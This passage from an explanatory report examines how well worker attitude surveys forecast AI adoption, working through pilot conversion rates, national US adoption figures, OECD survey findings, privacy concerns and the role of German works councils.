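The margin of error comes mostly from the small size of the pilot. The standard error is √(0.62² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 62 + 0.38² × 0.20 × 0.80 / 38), or about 4.4 percentage points, and doubling it gives a margin of about 9 points. The forecast is therefore 42% to 60%, which is below the 62% who said yes.

The company can check its forecast against the record of comparable tools. Suppose the national rates for its occupations average 60%, which implies that about 40% would be weekly users. That estimate could easily be wrong by 20 points. If the company weights each estimate by the inverse square of its margin, the pilot gets about five-sixths of the weight and the combined forecast is 49%, so the company can reasonably keep the 51%. If the record had implied 15%, the company should have asked what made the pilot so unusual, such as a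 trainer who sat with the staff and would not be there after launch.

If 15% of logged users only pretend to use the tool, effective use is 0.85 × 51%, or about 43%, with a range of roughly 36% to 51%. The company should skip this discount if the pilot already counted only people whose drafts ended up in finished work, because applying it would subtract the pretenders twice. It also needs a new estimate if the pilot had no usage targets but managers plan to set them afterwards, because targets raise both logged use and pretence.

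With these rates the forecast is always 20% plus half the share of staff who say yes. Even if everybody said yes, only 70% would become weekly users, and if everybody said no, 20% still would. A rise of 10 points in favourable answers, from 62% to 72%, adds only 5 points:

0.72 × 0.70 + 0.28 × 0.20 = 56%

Even those 5 points hold only if people who switched to yes after a presentation behave like those who had said yes all along. They may still behave like people who said no. In the Danish ChatGPT experiment, information changed workers' beliefs but had no detectable effect on their use of ChatGPT.

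When the pilot group has the same mix of attitudes as the whole staff, the survey adds little, because the company can forecast directly from the usage log, where 51 of 100 pilot participants became weekly users. The survey becomes useful when the company moves to a group with a different mix. If only 40% of staff at a second site say yes, the pilot's rates of weekly use (70% among those who said yes and 20% among the rest) give a forecast of 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.20, or 40%. These rates may not carry over fully, though, because people at a site with fewer enthusiasts have fewer colleagues to learn from.

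Volunteers cause a more serious error. Suppose the 100 people in the pilot had all volunteered, 90 of them had said yes, and the conversion rates were again 70% and 20%. Then 65% of the pilot would be weekly users. Applying the rates to the company's real mix of answers brings the forecast back to 51%, but this corrects only for the higher share of yes answers among volunteers. A volunteer who says yes is probably keener than a colleague who says yes because the form asked, and may also have more suitable work. If the true rates across the company are 50% and 10%, the right forecast is 35%, far outside the stated margin. The company can't detect this error from the pilot, because only volunteers tried the tool. Drawing the pilot group at random from the staff list avoids the problem.

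| Change to the example | Forecast of weekly use |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| 15% of users only pretend | 43% |
| Favourable answers rise by 10 points | 56% |
| 100 staff, of the same mix, still have no licence on the date | 46% |
| 400 staff don't answer the survey and behave like those who said no | 39% |
| Volunteers made the pilot's rates too high, and the true rates are 50% and 10% | 35% |

Three of these changes move the forecast by at least 8 points, about as much as the 9-point margin of error. That margin covers only chance differences in who was in the pilot, not a missing licence, a budget cut or a better rival product. A company that has kept its old forecasts can base the margin on their errors instead. If the last few missed by 15 points, a margin of 15 is more realistic than 9.

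The company should rely on the usage log as soon as it contains enough data. Suppose the company launches to 300 staff first. Allowing for the pilot's uncertainty and ordinary chance, the forecast is that between about 120 and 185 of them will be weekly users. If 140 are, the company can keep its forecast and narrow the range. If only 105 are, chance is an unlikely explanation, and conditions have probably changed since the pilot. Averaging the old forecast with the new result would leave the forecast too high, so the company should calculate new conversion rates from the 300 staff and look for the cause.

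The timing of the check also matters. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users applied generative AI to more of their tasks, which suggests that use deepens with practice, but enthusiasm can also wear off. A company that measures conversion in the fourth and twelfth weeks of a pilot can see whether it is rising or falling among its own staff.

### From one company to a country

A national forecast follows the same steps with weaker data, because nobody can run a pilot on a random sample of a country's workplaces. The choice of outcome also matters more, because the published figures for the United States differ widely.

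| Outcome in the United States | Share |
|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job, August 2026 | 40.5% |
| Employees who use AI at least weekly, published October 2026 | 28% |
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks, early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Work hours spent using generative AI, August 2026 | 5.3% |

The figures for workers and hours come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which follows the survey that Bick and colleagues used. The share of workers is almost eight times the share of hours, so a forecast of how much work will change should not use the share of workers in place of the share of hours. Yotzov and colleagues found the same pattern among executives, more than two-thirds of whom used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

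Bick and colleagues estimate AI's effect on economic output by multiplying each task's share of all work by the share of workers who use AI for it and by the productivity gain for those who do, then adding up the results. If report-writing were 10% of a country's work, 40% of the people who write reports used AI, and it made them 25% more productive, national output would rise by 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.25, or 1%. If reluctance held use to 30%, the rise would be 0.75%. Resistance that cuts use by a quarter therefore also cuts the output gain by a quarter, so a forecast has to account for resistance as well as for what the technology can do.

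National figures also need frequent revision. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the tracker found 40.7% of workers using generative AI in November 2025 and 45.2% in May 2026. Extending that trend would have given about 47% in August, but the survey found 40.5%, and the share of work hours spent using it fell from 6.3% to 5.3%. A fall of almost five points looks too large for chance alone, since each wave covers about 3,500 workers. But the respondents come from an online panel, and one wave may have reached a different mix of people.

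Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of American adults who used AI at least six days a week rose from 8% to 19% over roughly the same months. Fewer people may be using AI at work while the keenest users use it more. But the surveys asked different questions, and the next waves could easily change the picture. The tracker also reports that generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took, but this fast start did not prevent the fall in August.

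### Whether organisations or capabilities set the pace

A forecast several years ahead depends on how much reluctance can slow a technology that keeps improving. Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists the importance of barriers to adoption among the core disputes in the debate over AI and jobs.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation of society more than technical progress will. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They don't regard such barriers as permanent, and want researchers to ask how trials could become faster. An earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*,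 puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, notes that electricity took decades to change factories.

Peck's interviews support this view for 2026. The workplace consultant Brian Elliott told her that individuals report productivity gains but their companies see hardly any. Anthropic's IPO filing names "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to the company's growth. Companies list many risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so the mention does not show how large the obstacle is.

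Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that competition will override reluctance, because a country that declines to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind the others. They conclude that barriers can delay full automation but not prevent it. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Their examples include Britain's early 19th-century ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers evaded by taking the designs abroad, and American limits on strong encryption, which collapsed within five years in the 1990s. They accept that countries have restrained nuclear power and human cloning, but argue that nuclear power has good substitutes and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

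These examples concern whether a technology spreads between countries, so they are of little use in forecasting whether an accounts department will use it by next March. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects the determinism of the Mechanize essay and argues that people can influence which technologies come first. Barnett and colleagues give no date and concede that delay is possible, so someone could accept their whole argument and still forecast slow adoption over five years. Even the forum essay *AI is not normal technology*, which disputes much of what Narayanan and Kapoor claim, concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

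In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls slow diffusion an excuse for "missing capabilities". He points out that companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and a bad hire is expensive. He argues that firms would take on an AI that learned on the job as people do more easily than a new employee, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes and the company could copy one that had already proved itself. On this view, today's low usage reflects the limits of today's models and doesn't show how firms would treat better ones.

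Bick and colleagues offer a way to compare these positions. In their model, a worker uses AI for a task when the gain outweighs the burden, which includes learning the tool, privacy rules and personal reluctance. Better models raise the gain, so more workers use them. If a tool saves 20 minutes a week and the burden outweighs that saving for 60% of staff, the other 40% will use it, and a version that saves an hour may win over many of the rest. But no gain will win over a worker whose employer forbids entering client data. Patel's argument is strongest where the burdens are small and the tools weak. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is strongest where rules, liability or the design of the work impose burdens that a better model does not reduce.

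The evidence so far favours the organisational explanation for tools that a worker operates. In about 40% of occupations, between a fifth and a half of workers used generative AI. People in the same occupation could buy the same models, so the models' limits can't easily explain why only some used them, though jobs with the same title may differ. The share of workers using generative AI was also no higher in August 2026 than in November 2025, even though the models had improved.

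Competition has not yet put much pressure on reluctant firms. Peck cites the economist Torsten Slok's finding that, outside seven big technology firms, revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If that is right, companies that hold back are not obviously losing to those that adopt. But an average of hundreds of firms could hide a few adopters that are pulling ahead.

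Boards are also applying pressure. The recruiter Jeff Christian told Peck that some companies are replacing 20% to 30% of their executive team because those executives can't make the change to AI. Christian earns money from such replacements, and he did not say how many companies he meant. Such pressure can raise logged use without raising useful work, as the query quota at the Chinese medical-device firm apparently did.

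A forecaster who is unsure which view will prevail should publish both scenarios with their probabilities, not just an average. In an invented example, there is an 80% chance that use rises by 5 points in three years and a 20% chance that far more capable agents raise it by 40. The average is 12 points, which matches neither outcome. The forecast should also name an early sign of the second scenario, such as a sharp rise in the share of work hours.

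### Automation that needs no cooperation from its users

Surveys of users are useful because a tool does nothing until somebody uses it. Barnett and colleagues illustrate how this changes when a machine can work without a user. A vacuum cleaner only cleans a room if a cleaner turns up and operates it. A robot could clean the room on its own, and a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms.

The same applies to software. If claims handlers can ask an assistant to draft a decision, their opinion of it affects how many decisions it drafts. But if an agent reads the claim, decides it and pays the customer, no handler chooses whether to use it, so there is no stated intention to convert into a forecast of use. Even if 90% of claims handlers said in a survey that they would never use the agent, it could still settle every simple claim.

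A different set of people can stop or slow the agent. A manager has to give it the work, a compliance or legal department has to approve it, and sometimes a union has to agree, as the American dockworkers' contract requires for many kinds of new equipment. Customers can insist on a person or go elsewhere. Professional bodies and regulators can reserve the work for humans. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on legal advice from AI, and resistance to self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

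Concerns about liability already limit the use of some agents. Peck reports that banks worry about having to pay when an agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer didn't want. Rob Hornby of the consulting firm AlixPartners told her that anyone who might be liable is "just stopping the activity". The comparison between an AI and a new employee is weak here, because firms know who is responsible when an employee makes a mistake but may not know who pays for an agent's.

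Human approval also limits how much time an agent can save. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI feels like "kind of an unstoppable object", but also cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that can't be sped up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose a claim takes 100 minutes, including 20 for a manager's approval, and the agent does the rest instantly. The work then goes five times as fast, and a better agent can't speed it up further unless the manager agrees to approve less. At that point the manager's attitude matters more than the views of all the claims handlers.

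A forecast for such an agent depends on a few decisions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an insurer estimates a 70% chance that managers will hand over simple claims by the end of next year, a 60% chance that the legal department will approve, and an 80% chance that the union will agree. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all three happen is 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.80, or about 34%. They probably aren't independent, since a lawyer's approval would reassure a manager. Depending on how the decisions are linked, the chance could be anywhere from 10% to 60%.

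With the agent, the insurer will also settle either almost no simple claims automatically or almost all of them, so a forecast that 34% of claims will be automated is bound to be wrong. A forecast of 51% for the drafting assistant can come close because hundreds of people decide separately and their differences partly cancel out.

Surveys seldom ask these decision-makers what they would allow. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives about AI use and its expected effects, not whether they would let an agent act without supervision, and at what level of error. A questionnaire also works poorly for a group this small, since one legal director can outweigh a hundred respondents. A planner will learn more by interviewing each decision-maker about a specific case, then checking the answers against budgets, regulators' published rules, insurance terms and the expiry dates of union contracts.

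Workers keep some influence over an agent even when it needs no operator. Patel argues that most jobs depend on company-specific skills and that AI systems, as of late 2025, had no efficient way to learn them. Until they do, somebody who knows the work has to explain it, correct the agent's mistakes and take the cases it can't handle. Staff who oppose the agent can leave out a step when they describe the job, or send simple claims back as exceptions. The insurer should ask staff how many claims they expect to have to take over, rather than whether they would use the agent, and compare their answers with the number they actually take over.

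## Using attitude surveys in policy

Governments and international bodies survey workers to predict what they will do, to learn what they want or fear, and to show that workers were consulted. A survey can be good enough for one of these purposes and useless for another.

| Purpose | Evidence needed | Question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Later behaviour of the people who answered | How many workers will take up a free AI course? |
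| Preferences and fears | A representative sample, candid answers, and a system that respondents understand | Do shop staff want notice before software changes their shifts? |
| Consultation | A record that the people affected had the facts before the decision, could object, and got a reply | Did the employer consider the staff's objections? |

A survey that predicts behaviour badly can still be good evidence of preferences, because people often can't act on what they want. Suppose a retailer sets every shift with software, and 70% of staff say they would rather a manager did it, but everybody works the shifts the software assigns. No survey question could predict differences in behaviour, since there are none, but a regulator can still learn from the answers what staff would choose.

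Survey measures of preferences need separate tests. People should give much the same answer when the researcher rewords the question or asks it again some months later. It also helps to ask how much extra pay they would want in return for accepting the software. If 70% of workers oppose it but most of that group would accept it for 1% more pay, most of them dislike it only mildly.

For *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers what traits they wanted in AI systems that helped with their tasks, and 197 developers what traits they would build in. The workers preferred straightforward, tolerant and practical systems, whereas the developers emphasised politeness, strictness and imagination. A government could use that finding in its rules for buying software without knowing whether anyone would refuse to use a polite assistant. The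 workers rated only 171 tasks, though. Language models imitating workers supplied ratings for the full set of 10,131, which is no substitute for consulting workers themselves.

### The OECD surveys

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs paired surveys of workers and employers on AI. It first ran them in early 2022, with over 5,000 workers and over 2,000 employers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. In 2026 it surveyed over 22,000 workers and over 8,000 employers in 13 countries, with new questionnaires and more sectors.

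Only five countries took part both times, because Canada and France dropped out, so any comparison over time should cover only those five, the two original sectors and the questions that stayed the same. In the first survey, about three in five workers worried about losing their job to AI over the next ten years. In 2026, 16% of workers seriously feared losing their job to AI within one year, according to Kommersant's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026). The lower figure doesn't show that fear has fallen, because it counts only serious worry about a much shorter period, and the countries and sectors also changed.

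The 2026 results also show why fear is a poor forecast of job losses. While 16% of workers feared losing their jobs, 8% knew of AI-related cuts at their employer. Among employers using AI, 71% expected it to have no effect on staff numbers over the next year, and 11% had cut staff over the previous year, against 12% of other employers. A labour ministry that budgeted for 16% of the workforce becoming unemployed would almost certainly set aside far too much. But the same figure is reasonable support for requiring employers to warn staff early, since such a rule is partly meant to relieve uncertainty.

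Employers' answers don't prove that workers are wrong to worry. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI* concludes that the risk seems greater for people at large employers, but a percentage of employers counts each employer once, however many people work there. Kommersant reports that among firms that had cut staff because of AI, 38% had frozen hiring, 28% had dismissed people and 31% had done both. A hiring freeze mainly hurts people who don't have the job yet, and a survey of a firm's workers doesn't include them.

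### From survey answers to official advice

A good deal of policy advice draws on the first OECD survey. *Using AI in the workplace* (OECD, 2024) reports that around 80% of AI users said AI had improved their performance. Users were more than four times as likely to say it had improved working conditions as to say it had worsened them.

Some of the advice goes further than the survey findings. The OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace* found that training and consultation were "associated with" better outcomes for workers. A later set of OECD slides for policymakers says that outcomes for workers "are better when they are consulted", which most readers would take as cause and effect. Statista's *Share of employers that have consulted workers on AI* reports a 19-percentage-point difference in manufacturing between employers that had consulted workers and those that hadn't. It adds that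 consultation may have led employers to use AI better, or simply made people feel better about it. Good employers may also both consult their staff and choose better tools. A large employer could test whether consultation itself improves outcomes by consulting staff first at a random half of its sites.

The evidence for training is old and indirect. An OECD report of July 2026 argues for more support for skills, partly because firms in the first survey named lack of skills as a barrier to adopting AI more often than anything except cost. Those firms answered before ChatGPT was released. Some may have meant they couldn't hire machine-learning specialists, which a general course on chatbots wouldn't fix. The report also cites a newer finding that half of the small and medium-sized firms not using generative AI lacked the skills for it. This is better evidence, but these firms may face other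 obstacles too, so a training programme based on it should start with a trial.

It is hard to find a national government that openly based a rule, a training budget or a deployment target on worker attitudes in 2025 or 2026. The nearest case is a draft resolution of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2026), which a committee adopted on 8 September. The Assembly consists of national parliamentarians, and its resolutions don't bind governments. The draft cites OECD evidence that AI can improve job quality by raising performance, reducing physical strain and automating routine tasks, and it warns of intrusive monitoring and opaque decisions.

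The draft's claim about performance matches what AI users told the OECD, and the survey supports it because the claim is only that AI *can* improve jobs. Workers are also the best judges of their own strain. The survey could not support a claim that AI improves jobs across Europe, because it covered two sectors and the favourable answers came from people still using AI, not from anyone who had given it up or lost their job to it.

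### American measurement under the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked the main US statistical agencies to study AI's effects on the labour market. Goldschlag reviews the data available to them in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*. The main federal survey of workers, the Current Population Survey, reaches more than 65,000 households a month but has no questions about AI, so researchers combine its job data with AI exposure scores. Policymakers can therefore learn from federal statistics roughly how many firms use AI, but not how workers use it or what they think of it.

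Even the figures for firms are difficult to compare. For the Bureau of Economic Analysis' work under the plan, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) combined four Census surveys, which offered firms three, four, five and six possible answers about their AI use. The paper reduced these to yes or no, and counted firms as users even if they had only tested AI.

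On that measure, the share of firms using AI rose from 3.4% in 2018 to 5.2% in 2022, then fell to 4.4% in 2023. The fall may not be real, because the 2022 figure covers three years of activity and the 2023 figure covers two weeks. In the 2022 data, 24.6% of firms didn't know whether they used AI. If a quarter of those did, the true share was more than twice the published 5.2%.

Goldschlag found estimates of AI use in 2025 ranging from 9% to 78% of businesses, so an official could find a figure to support almost any policy. The 78% is the American result from the executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which counted any AI-related technology, including robots and autonomous vehicles.

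### Favourable answers are not consent

Suppose a health ministry wants to introduce AI scheduling in hospitals and cites an OECD survey in which 80% of AI users said AI had improved their performance. None of those users answered as hospital staff, and the question wasn't about scheduling. The figure leaves out workers who don't use AI, so if 30% of workers in the surveyed sectors used it, those who reported an improvement would make up 24% of the workforce there. Their answers also don't amount to consent, which applies to a particular use and requires that people know the terms and can refuse.

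A favourable survey answer does not show that people are ready for automation. Hospital staff might welcome the software but lack the training, time or data to use it safely. The ministry would need to check these directly.

### Hostile answers do not forecast slow adoption

Young Americans illustrate the opposite error. In a Pew Research Center survey, 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI (Stan, 2026, *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI*). Yet young people are far ahead of older people in using AI, according to the OECD outlook described in *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (Gibson, 2026).

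The European Central Bank's consumer survey has a similar result. Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* reports that in August 2026, 44% of employed respondents used AI at work at least weekly and about 18% daily, while worries about job security persisted. These are comparisons of groups, so the worried people may not be the ones using AI most, but the results still show that widespread worry and widespread use can coexist.

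A government that treated the worry people report in surveys as a forecast of adoption could waste money paying firms to promote AI to young staff who already use it, or delay rules on AI in recruitment because it wrongly expected slow adoption. Hostility can still slow adoption in other ways, such as through elections and union demands, but planners have to estimate that effect from evidence about those channels, not from a survey question about feelings.

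### Proposals for better official data

Goldschlag makes eleven proposals for US statistics. They include asking firms about AI every year in the Annual Business Survey, whose results now come out about two years late, and adding AI questions to the Current Population Survey. Agencies would also link firms' answers to records of hiring and departures, sign agreements to share data with AI companies, and have those companies produce usage figures by a standard method.

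Most of these proposals would improve knowledge of firms and jobs. The additions to the Current Population Survey would record how workers use AI and how they see it affecting them. But none of the proposals would connect a worker's answers to that worker's own use, a link that forecasts of resistance lack.

Panels, in which researchers question the same people several times, would help even without usage records. If 40% of workers use AI in two successive years, perhaps nobody changed, or perhaps a tenth of the workforce stopped and another tenth started. With a panel, researchers can see which happened and ask the people who stopped why. They can also compare what people said in spring they would do with what they report in autumn, which gives a national conversion rate.

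A standard definition of use should specify which tools count, the period covered, how often someone must use them, and whether the employer provided them. Agencies will have to revise it as the technology changes. If they don't link the old and new figures, the two will be hard to compare, as the jump in the Census figures in November 2025 shows.

### The privacy objection

Linking survey answers to usage records would produce better forecasts, but it could also expose workers. A worker might tell a researcher that they avoid the official assistant, while the log might show that they paste the same work into a banned chatbot. An employer who saw both could discipline them for either. Workers worried about such data before anyone proposed linking it. The OECD's *AI and work* records concerns about data collection, privacy, pressure to perform and biased decisions.

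Removing names from survey results doesn't guarantee that answers stay private. Suppose an employer reports in March that four people in a team of ten avoid an automation tool, and in April, after one has left, that three out of nine do. If nobody else's answer has changed, anyone who knows who left can tell that this person reported avoiding the tool. Consent is also weaker at work than elsewhere, because employees may doubt that they can safely refuse.

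The objection is strongest against an employer that links its own staff's answers to its own logs, since the same managers decide pay and dismissals. It is much weaker against a statistical agency. US law bars the Census Bureau from using individual answers for anything but statistics, and the Bureau withholds results that might identify a firm. Goldschlag notes that about 28% of the state-level figures in the Bureau's fortnightly business survey are missing for this reason.

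Two other designs expose people less. In one, workers download their own usage history, review it and decide whether to share it with researchers. The other compares each team's average answer with its average use of the tool, without linking individual records. Team averages can show whether teams that report dislike use the tool less, though they can't produce a conversion rate for each answer. That is enough for most policy purposes, and individual links are better kept for small volunteer studies run by outside researchers.

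### Works councils and bargaining

German law gives employees a way to raise objections without a survey. Workplaces with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council. According to IAB-Forum, the council hears grievances and negotiates with the employer on matters such as transfers, dismissals and working hours. It is separate from a trade union, although many council members belong to one.

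Employers can't go ahead on some subjects without the works council's agreement. Brenscheidt (2026), in *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany*, a guide for employers, calls this a veto rather than a right to be consulted. The veto covers AI systems that can monitor performance or behaviour, according to the CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026). Many AI office assistants log what each person does, so the veto probably covers them, along with any project to link survey answers to those logs. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides, so a council can delay and reshape a system but can't always stop it.

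A council can learn things that a survey can't. It can demand to know what a system records and ask follow-up questions, and staff can complain through a representative without putting their own names to the complaint. Council members also have special protection against dismissal. Negotiation shows how much an objection matters, because the council has to decide what it would accept in return. The American dockworkers' contract showed this too, when the union traded its refusal of all automation for limits on particular cranes.

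Consultation can still miss the main objection. In the first OECD survey, as Statista reports, employers and workers were least likely to discuss job losses and wages, while skills and training came up most often. A ministry that relied on the minutes of those meetings would conclude that workers mainly wanted training. Many eligible German workplaces also have no works council, and a council may overstate an objection to AI to win concessions on other issues.

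There is little evidence on how works councils affect the adoption of automation. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, combined German employment records with data on which plants had installed industrial robots, and found that works councils lowered the risk that existing workers would lose their jobs when a plant automated. This is strong evidence that councils change who is harmed by automation, but it doesn't show whether they slow it down, and robots are a different technology from office AI.

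heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation* reports a study by Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute in which employees' willingness to go along with AI often depended on whether the works council was involved. The CHRO Association advises employers to involve councils early, because councils that help to introduce AI report higher acceptance and smoother work. These reports may overstate the effect of involvement, because the councils are judging their own efforts and firms on good terms with their staff are more likely to involve them.

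The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker voice and AI adoption* says that how worker representation influences AI is largely unstudied. Its researchers are combining German firms' official records with new employer surveys to find out whether works councils affect which AI systems firms adopt and how they use them. Until the results are available, forecasters should assume that a German works council is likely to delay adoption and set conditions on it, and should check any agreements the council has signed to see what objections it raised.
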